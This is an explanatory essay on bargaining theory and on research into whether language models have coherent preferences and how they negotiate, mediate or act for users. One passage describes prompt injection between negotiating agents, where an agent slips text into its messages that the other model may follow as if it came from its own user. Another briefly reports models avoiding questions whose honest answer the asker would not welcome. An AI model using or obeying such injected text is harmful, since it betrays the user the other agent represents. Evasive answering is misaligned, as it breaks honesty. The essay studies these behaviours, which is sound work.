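Suppose Ann and Ben divide 100 chips, each worth $1 to Ann and $3 to Ben, and both care only about their expected earnings. The Nash solution is scale invariant, so it still gives them 50 chips each, worth $50 to Ann and $150 to Ben. Equal earnings would require giving Ann 75 chips and Ben 25, so that each earns $75. When the chips are worth the same to both people, both rules give the same split, so an equal split in such an experiment is not evidence for Nash's theory over simple equality.

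In a 2020 paper, Noemí Navarro and Róbert Veszteg tested the axioms separately in unstructured bargaining, where people negotiate without a fixed order of offers. Their data supported efficiency, symmetry, contraction independence and the monotonicity axiom that Kalai and Smorodinsky had proposed to replace contraction independence. But scale invariance failed, and equal division was the most common agreement. A significant fraction of agreements left one person with less than they would have had without a deal.

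An unequal disagreement point shows how that can happen. Suppose Ann gets 60 units if the talks fail, Ben gets nothing, and there are again 100 units to divide. There are three natural ways to use this fact:

| | Ann | Ben |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nash solution | 80 | 20 |
| Equal division | 50 | 50 |
| Equal division, unless someone could do better alone | 60 | 40 |

The Nash solution gives Ann her 60 and half of the remaining 40. Equal division leaves her 10 units worse off than no deal, so she should refuse it if she cares only about her own earnings. The last rule, which economists call "deal me out", splits everything equally unless one person's fallback is worth more than half, in which case that person gets exactly what the fallback is worth. On average, this rule came closest to the agreements that Navarro and Veszteg observed. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions fit them poorly.

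But people sometimes give up equality for higher earnings. Fabio Galeotti, Maria Montero and Anders Poulsen reported in 2019 that pairs avoided an equal deal if another deal was better for both of them. Many pairs also chose an unequal deal with higher total earnings over one that was equal and efficient. They did so more often when the unequal deal was worth more to the person it favoured, even though this increased the inequality.

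The same experiments found a compromise effect between bargainers, like the one that made the middle camera popular with individual buyers. This effect violates contraction independence, an axiom that Navarro and Veszteg's data supported. Both findings may hold if a middle option attracts more attention in some sets of deals than in others, but treating the axiom as confirmed or refuted would be risky.

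Equal splits don't require utility functions, but the parties must agree on what to equalize. This is easy with money, but for holidays, privacy or pain relief they would first have to find a common measure, and one of them may not have one.

### Software that doesn't expect people to maximize

People who build negotiating programs have to do so before this debate is settled. Raz Lin, Sarit Kraus and their colleagues built QOAgent to negotiate with people whose reasoning is limited and whose priorities the program isn't given. In one of their scenarios, an employer and a job candidate negotiate the terms of a job.

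QOAgent assumes that the other party is one of several types, each with different priorities, and updates its estimate of which type it faces as offers arrive. It looks for an offer that does reasonably well for both sides, based on how highly each would rank it and how acceptable it seems, rather than maximizing its own expected utility. This is closer to the mediator who proposes whatever both parties are likely to accept than to Nash's formula.

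In tests against people in two scenarios, QOAgent reached more agreements than human negotiators. In most cases it got significantly better results for itself than people in the same role. So a negotiator can do well without treating the other side as an expected utility maximizer.

The tests provide less evidence about people with gaps in their preferences. QOAgent's model requires that each side's preferences fit an additive utility function, which scores each issue and adds up the scores. A candidate with scores for salary and promotion prospects may pursue them badly, but can always say which of two contracts is better. The program has no type for a candidate who can't weigh salary against promotion prospects at all.

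### Whether individual errors cancel out

A defender of bargaining theory could say that it was never meant to predict what each person does. If people's mistakes are random, their agreements should still centre on the theory's solution.

Nielsen and Rigotti's participants usually kept to their stated preferences when they had to choose, and the researchers conclude that forced choices probably approximate people's tastes fairly well in simple experiments. But the inconsistencies are concentrated in particular comparisons. Circular choices made up 4.0 percent of the forced choices the researchers checked, compared with 1.7 percent of stated preferences when people could also call options tied or incomparable. About 29 percent of the circular forced choices involved a pair that the person had called tied or incomparable, so ties and incomparability can explain only some of the inconsistency.

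The defence is weaker for bargaining. If Ann and Ben's errors were random, pairs like them would average about 50 chips each. If most pairs instead shift chips towards Ann to equalize earnings, a larger sample will only make the difference from Nash's prediction clearer. Navarro and Veszteg's rejection of scale invariance suggests a systematic departure of this kind.

A defender of Nash's theory can reply that the experiments measure money, while the theory is about utility. If Ben dislikes earning three times as much as Ann, his utility isn't simply his earnings, and the Nash solution may be the equal split. This is possible, but it makes the theory very hard to test, because an economist who worked out Ben's utility from the deal he accepted could make Nash's formula fit almost any division.

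A fairer test would first measure each person's attitude to gambles and to inequality, then use the results to predict the deal. It could also let people say which deals they can't compare with walking away. None of the experiments that found gaps in people's rankings had two people negotiate with each other, so it is unclear whether people with such gaps hold out for something clearly better, as Bewley's cautious rule suggests, or accept the equal split to avoid the comparison.

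## How far language models fit bargaining theory

The negotiating program QOAgent scored each issue and added up the scores. Newer programs often run on a large language model, which is trained on vast amounts of text and takes instructions in ordinary sentences. Those sentences rarely define a utility function, so a model acting for a user has to infer what that person wants from what they wrote. The model may also have tendencies of its own that affect what it agrees to. Whether its own choices fit a stable ranking is therefore a separate question from whether it can follow someone else's ranking.

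### Tasks that models choose and then do

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, object that most studies only ask models what they would prefer. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), for example, asked models to choose between two outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 percent fall in global poverty. They found that more capable models had more coherent preferences, but a model's answers had no consequences for it. Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) instead studied trade-offs in an artificial game where a model earns points but is penalized, for example by being shut down, if it earns the maximum.

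Wang and colleagues made 20 models from 10 providers carry out whatever they chose. They ran three experiments:

- The model chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, one with twice as many items as the other. Some tasks were tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, and some were creative, such as writing crossword clues.
- The model chose which of two questions to answer. There were 180 real questions from the website Quora, and 20 synthetic ones designed to draw out the kind of text that models write when they can write anything they like.
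- The model chose which of two professional tasks to start on, from a set covering nine sectors of the economy. The researchers cut off its work after a page or less, but the model didn't know that they would.

Wang and colleagues use "preference" to mean only a stable disposition to choose one thing over another. In that sense, the models had strong preferences. Among tasks with the same length of output, they usually chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious. They nearly always picked the synthetic "leisure" questions over the real ones, and they avoided questions whose honest answer the asker would not welcome. Given a choice between its favourite and least favourite kinds of question, a model would typically pick the favourite 97 percent of the time.

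Wang and colleagues measured coherence by taking three options at a time and checking whether a model's choices formed a cycle, such as choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A. On the questions, more capable models had fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67. But several models tended to pick whichever option came first, or whichever came second. When the researchers excluded models that strongly favored one position, the correlation on the questions weakened to −0.60, and a rank correlation, which gives less weight to extreme cases, was no longer statistically significant. On the professional tasks, the correlation among the remaining 13 models was only −0.25. With so few models, that result is compatible with anything from a steep fall in cycles to a modest rise as capability increases.

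Wang and colleagues prefer the results with every model included, because a circular preference is incoherent whatever causes it. But the cause matters to a negotiator. If a model always picks the first option and the order is random, its choices run in a circle a quarter of the time, as often as if it tossed a coin. A mediator who asks each question in both orders won't mistake this habit for a circular preference, but the model will seem indifferent between all the options, even though it may have a preference that the habit hid. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) calls such models "position-locked" and leaves one out of a comparison for this reason. It also finds that translating 18 dilemmas into English changed between two and six of a typical model's answers.

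### Six tests with investments

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, gave 12 models a narrower problem. Each investment had an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures how widely the return varies, and the model had to answer at once with a single letter. The researchers scored the answers from 0 to 1 on six tests:

| Test | What the model has to do | Lowest score | Highest score |
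| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | Reply with one of the letters on offer | 0.758 | 1.000 |
| Reflexivity | Treat two copies of one investment alike | 0.000 | 0.836 |
| Monotonicity | Favour a higher return with less risk | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Transitivity | Avoid running in a circle | 0.857 | 1.000 |
| Continuity | Pass through a tie as one option gradually improves | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Keep the same odds when a worse third option appears | 0.122 | 0.920 |

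The models did very well on the tests about the investments themselves. Eleven of the 12 scored above 0.95 on transitivity. They did badly when only the presentation changed. Given two identical investments, nine of them almost always picked the same letter. Buchanan and Foster point out that the models lose nothing by this, since the investments are the same.

The last row is more worrying. A model would score 0.122 if adding a third option that nobody should want changed the odds between the first two by a factor of about 15. This is a form of menu dependence, like Ben's response to the winter package. The shift often doesn't change the choice, because a model that favours one investment by 1,000 to 1 will still nearly always pick it at 70 to 1. But it can reverse a choice between nearly tied options, which negotiators often face. It also makes the odds an unreliable measure of strength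 of preference, which Nash's formula needs.

"Completeness" in this table is a much weaker condition than in bargaining theory, because a model with no preferences among the investments would get the top score if it always replied "A".

### Why a forced choice can't reveal a gap

In all of these experiments, the model had to pick something. To see what that hides, take the person choosing between law and music, who weighs money and art in two ways and prefers an option only if it wins on both. Imagine a model with the same preferences. It can't compare the two careers, or compare music with a slightly better legal career, but the experimenter insists on an answer. What the experimenter sees depends on how the model gets to one:

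| How the model settles on an answer | Picks law over music | Picks better law over music |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always lets money count heavily | 100% | 100% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% |
| Takes the first option, in a random order | 50% | 50% |
| Gives money a random weight from 30 to 70 percent | 50% | 81% |

In the top row, the model looks as if it prefers law. In the bottom row, it looks like an ordinary agent whose options are tied and whose choices are somewhat noisy, since a small improvement breaks the tie. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) uses a version of the bottom row to describe what people do when they are forced to choose between options they can't compare. So a utility function can fit forced choices very well even if the chooser doesn't have one.

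Only the coin toss produces the pattern that the small-improvement test is designed to detect, but a habit of taking the first option produces the same pattern. An experimenter can distinguish the two by examining the results separately for each order in which the options are presented. No number of forced choices between these careers would reveal the gap in the top row.

The same problem affects the data models learn from, because developers often collect people's preferences by asking them to pick one of two options. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) discusses a participant who had to decide whether a kidney should go to someone who would live 10 more years and had one dependent, or to someone who would live 20 more years and had none. People often hesitate over such questions or answer them inconsistently. The paper argues that forced comparisons misrepresent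 these answers by giving a choice made in conflict the same authority as a firm judgement.

### Making one option better, step by step

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, applied an idea similar to the small-improvement test on a large scale. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' study and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive, by varying the feature that made it worth choosing. Another model checked the order of the versions, and 100 sets remained. They then compared each version with 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times each, and switched the order of the two options for half of the trials.

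If a model's values are coherent, its chance of choosing an outcome should never fall as the outcome improves. The table shows how often that was true for three sizes of one model, with and without time to reason before answering:

| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

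Reasoning improved coherence at every size, but the largest model was less coherent than the middle one. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated how coherent models are, and that coherence doesn't simply grow with capability. This doesn't necessarily contradict Wang and colleagues, because the two studies measure different things. Wang and colleagues compared 20 models, from quite weak to very strong, and looked for circular preferences among unrelated tasks. A model can have few circular preferences and still respond erratically when someone changes one feature of an option.

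The test is also very strict, as Ajayi and colleagues say. If a model picks the fourth version 50 percent of the time and the fifth 48 percent of the time, the whole series fails. They therefore also report other measures of the trend.

These failures are not evidence of incomparability, nor are the successes evidence against it. If a model chose at random because it couldn't compare the options, its choice rate would almost certainly dip somewhere in seven steps and it would fail, while a model stuck at exactly 50 percent would pass. The experiment could be adapted to look for incomparability by searching for alternatives against which a model stays near 50 percent over several steps, even though it reliably picks the better of two versions when offered both. It would also have to rule out that the model was just taking the first option, which would give exactly 50 percent here.

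### Letting models decline to choose

A more direct approach is to let the model answer that it has no preference. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, did this with 24 models and 16 values, including privacy and truthfulness. The models compared the values in the abstract and then faced moral dilemmas in which the values conflicted. In one version they had to choose, while in the other they could also answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends".

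In the abstract comparisons, between 48 and 100 percent of each model's answers were neutral. In the dilemmas, Llama models mostly still chose an option, while some Mistral models gave a neutral answer nearly every time.

Allowing neutral answers in the abstract comparisons also made the remaining answers more informative. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, the correlation between the values it ranked highly and the values it favoured in forced dilemmas rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. People who could decline to choose between headsets were also more consistent. But when the models could stay neutral in the dilemmas as well, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them, because too few non-neutral answers remained to build a ranking.

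This is the best evidence that forced choices make models look more decisive than they are, but it is weaker evidence that their preferences have gaps. "Depends" is a sensible reply when a model is asked whether privacy matters more than truthfulness, because the question gives none of the details that would help to answer it. The models also faced no penalty for staying neutral, whereas the people in the headset experiment paid to defer. And developers may have trained some models to sound balanced about values, regardless of how those models would act in practice.

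How often models decline also seems to depend on the kind of question. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) gave 13 models conflicting information from different kinds of source and let them answer that the question couldn't be settled. Most seldom gave that answer, although they had too little information to settle the question. Their preferences among the sources were never circular, and 11 of the 13 ranked the sources in the same order whether or not they could decline.

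An agent that can rank every outcome may still decline to choose. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, asked models whether a patient had a disease and let them defer the decision. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed disease and 0.5 for deferring. If the chance of disease is p, the expected penalty is 1 − p for diagnosing it and 4p for ruling it out. Deferring has the lowest expected penalty when p is between 12.5 and 50 percent, so an agent whose utility function matched these penalties would defer in that range. In some of the study's settings, the models deferred nearly every time, as such an agent would if the penalty for deferring were close to zero.

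### Whether a model can say what it wants

Yamin and colleagues used these decisions to ask how well models know their own priorities. For each model, they worked out which costs best explained its choices, given its own estimates of the chance of disease. They also asked the model directly what costs it would use. The table shows how many of its decisions each set of costs accounts for:

| | Costs the model states | Costs fitted to its choices | Fitted costs, when the model sees its own estimate |
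| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

The middle column is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that always deferred would perfectly fit a near-zero cost of deferring. The last column is better evidence. When the prompt included each model's own estimate, the models deferred less but followed a consistent rule more closely. However, including the estimate also changed the costs that the models seemed to be minimizing, so a mediator couldn't treat either set of costs as the models' true preferences.

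Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, found a similar mismatch in a simpler setting. Models chose between two drugs, policies or pieces of software, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. A formula that gave each attribute a fixed weight predicted about 80 percent of new choices, but the attribute that the model named as most important mattered most in the formula only 61 percent of the time. That figure somewhat overstates the agreement, because only attributes that favour the chosen option can count, which makes a chance match more likely than one in four. However, the formula is only an approximation, so some of the mismatches may come from errors in the formula.

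This complicates any method in which the parties declare their utilities. In Kıbrıs's tariff game, a party misreported its utility function to get a better deal, but a model's stated priorities may be wrong even when the model gains nothing from the error.

It may be safer to watch what a model does in a similar situation. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, gave models 15 standard tests of how much they care about their own payoff, other people's payoffs, equality and the environment. The results didn't consistently predict how the models behaved in three games where these aims conflict. A description fitted to a model's play in one game helped predict its play in the others. The description separated what the model seemed to value from how well it planned, so a short-sighted mistake didn't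 count as selfishness.

Older models also made decisions that didn't match the principles they stated. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked three models for general principles and then for decisions in particular cases, and found that small changes in the prompt often reversed the decision. Some of these changes were relevant to the decision, though. In one example, the general question is about sacrificing one life to save five, but in a later case two people die instead of one, so someone could reasonably answer the two differently.

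### When the model acts for a user

A model that negotiates for a user needs a stable estimate of the user's preferences. It doesn't need preferences of its own, and ideally any it had wouldn't affect the negotiation. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' estimates are stable. Six models read a short description of a user and estimated, in dollars, what flights, apartments and hotel rooms were worth to that user.

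The test compares a model's answers to two kinds of question. Suppose one hotel room costs $200 and another costs $260. When asked about each room separately, a model estimates that the user would pay up to $250 for the first and $330 for the second. The user would then gain $50 from the first room and $70 from the second, and should prefer the second until its price rises by $20. If the model, when asked to compare the rooms directly, instead estimates that the second would have to be $15 cheaper for the user to prefer it, no single set of values fits its answers, and its recommendation depends on which question it was asked.

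For every model, Ford and colleagues could rule out that a single set of dollar values lay behind all of its average answers. The best-fitting values had a typical error of 2 to 6 percent of the price for flights and apartments, and 19 to 45 percent for hotels. The models clearly favoured opposite options under the two ways of asking in 2 to 12.5 percent of the comparisons, depending on the model.

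Bargaining depends on the gain over having no deal, and a 2 percent error in valuation can be a large share of that gain. If an apartment costs $2,000 and is worth $2,100 to the user, the error is about 40 percent of the gain and could easily turn an acceptable rent into an unacceptable one. People also give inconsistent valuations, and Ford and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, so the models may be no worse than the users they represent.

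The model may also fill in things the user leaves out, such as their attitude to risk, which few people mention when they ask an agent to negotiate. All 12 of Buchanan and Foster's models were risk-averse, but some more than others. By their estimates, the least cautious model would accept a standard deviation of 20 points instead of 10 if the expected return rose from 5 percent to about 6, while the most cautious would require about 9. Under the Nash solution, a more cautious party gets a worse deal, so a user could lose money just by choosing one company's model over another's.

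Buchanan and Foster could correct this by further training, which gave one small model the attitude to risk that they had specified. Instructions in the prompt are a less reliable remedy:

- When Yamin and colleagues told models which costs to use, the models usually moved in the right direction. But GPT-5 moved in the wrong direction in 12.5 percent of cases with high reasoning and 25 percent with minimal reasoning.
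- When Mahajan and colleagues gave models a ranking of 16 values to follow, which was the ranking each model had stated itself, many of them followed it less closely than before.
- Abels and colleagues told models to play characters with particular priorities. Their play broadly reflected those priorities, though how well varied with the model and the game.

### What happens when models negotiate

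*How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (2024) built an early platform for models to negotiate with one another and reported some irrational behaviour. In the largest experiment since then, a competition described in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues recruited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for a negotiating agent. Every agent negotiated with every other, in about 120,000 negotiations across three settings: the sale of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. The rental and the job involved several issues, so both sides could gain by trading concessions.

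All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model. The competition therefore can't show how model strength affects a negotiation, but it is a good way to study the effects of wording. Another model rated how much warmth (friendliness and sympathy for the other side) each set of instructions called for. Warm agents reached agreement more often and left their counterparts more satisfied. In negotiations over several issues, they also earned more points overall. Among negotiations that ended in a deal, however, warm agents earned less than cold ones, and dominant agents claimed more.

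Suppose a warm agent gets 45 points from each deal and reaches a deal 90 percent of the time, while a cold one gets 55 points and reaches a deal 60 percent of the time. The warm agent averages 40.5 points and the cold one 33. Nash's theory can't account for the difference in how often they reach a deal, because its parties always agree when there is something to gain. The warm agent is closer to Bastianello and LiCalzi's mediator, who gives up part of the best possible deal for a better chance of any deal.

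Warmth may not be the cause, because the participants chose how warm to make their agents, and those who asked for warmth may also have written better instructions in other ways. Vaccaro and colleagues also found that people reacted to the agents much as other agents did. In this part of the competition, 259 people negotiated with the agents 1,550 times, and the satisfaction scores of people and agents correlated at 0.54.

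Vaccaro and colleagues also describe prompt injection, a tactic that has no counterpart between people. An agent slips text into its messages that the other model may follow as if it came from that model's own user. Nash assumed that neither party could deceive the other about its tastes, and he had no reason to consider that one party might change the other's tastes.

*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) found that agents did better under a structured protocol than when they chatted until they agreed. The paper compares this with a 2024 result by Hua and colleagues, who made models more rational by guiding them step by step towards an equilibrium. It also repeated its experiment with a second model, because an attempt to reproduce an earlier negotiation benchmark had shown that such results can change with the model and the software around it.

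None of this tests whether an agent can handle incomparable deals. An experimenter who scores a negotiation in points has already decided how much salary a day's holiday is worth, so any two deals can be compared by their totals.

### Models as mediators

A mediator has to notice when a party's stated preferences don't settle a question. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, tested four models on this skill by asking them questions about lists of preferences. The models did much worse on questions that the lists didn't answer, and in several settings they almost never said that the information was insufficient.

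If Jack, from Nash's barter example, ranks four objects in the order ball, book, pen, knife, his ranking doesn't tell us whether he would rather have the ball and the knife or the book and the pen. All four models nearly always treated the bundle with the favourite object as the better one, even when it contained one item and the other contained 20, and they rarely mentioned that this was an assumption. A mediator that reasons like this will propose that Jack give up the book and the pen for the ball and the knife, and will report this as a gain, although he never said he preferred them.

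The models made other mistakes when they had to combine separate comparisons into a ranking. If Jack prefers the ball to the book and the book to the pen, he prefers the ball to the pen. If no such chain connects two objects, they are unranked. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to rank two objects even when no chain connected them, sometimes by counting how many other objects each one beat. GPT-5.2 and an open model from the same company often stopped searching too soon and declared objects unranked when a chain did exist.

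Hosseini and colleagues tried several remedies. Offering "there is not enough information to decide" as an answer helped, especially in multiple-choice questions, but it also led Claude 4.5 Sonnet to pick that answer when the preferences did provide enough information. Telling the models not to make assumptions didn't reliably work. Letting them write and run programs removed the errors that came from long lists, but they still got every question about bundles wrong because they had written the assumption into the program.

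A related skill is recognizing when no acceptable deal exists. Hosseini and colleagues asked the models to match people with partners, or to reallocate objects, so that no group would want to break away. When people are indifferent between some options, the stricter versions of this problem may have no solution. When the models were allowed to answer that no solution existed, they spotted more of the impossible cases but also called many solvable ones impossible. In the data sale, a mediator making that second mistake would tell A and B that no deal is possible when a price could have suited both.

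A program can quickly work out what follows from a list of preferences by applying simple rules, so there is little reason to leave that job to a language model's judgement. The model could turn each party's words into a list of comparisons, which the parties could correct before anyone relied on it. A program that people have checked could then work out which deals those comparisons rank.

### Which assumptions are safe

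How much of bargaining theory applies to a model depends more on the task than on the model. If deals differ in one or two numbers, as the investments did, it is reasonable to assume that a model ranks them and that its ranking is rarely circular, so an ordinal method could work. For conflicts between values, or work tasks with many features, a model may produce a ranking largely because it is asked for an answer. Models seem to choose more coherently when they have time to reason, but evidence is mixed on whether more capable models are also more coherent.

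It is much less certain that language models have strengths of preference, or that their preferences between two options stay the same when other options are added or removed. The Nash bargaining solution requires both, so its output for two language models would be falsely precise unless somebody supplied the utilities. When a user supplies them, the theory applies to the user's preferences, and the remaining doubt is whether the model will follow them.

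The user can check some of this before the talks begin by asking the agent about a few deals in both orders, with and without an obviously bad extra option, and with one deal slightly improved. The user can also check how the agent handles issues that don't matter to the user, by adapting the test in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026). The test tells a model that a user prefers stable options to variable ones but is indifferent between vivid and muted finishes. In separate tasks, it then asks the model to report what the description says and to make a choice with "indifferent" as one of the answers. An agent that can report that its user has no preference about the finish, but picks one anyway, might give up something the user does care about to get it.
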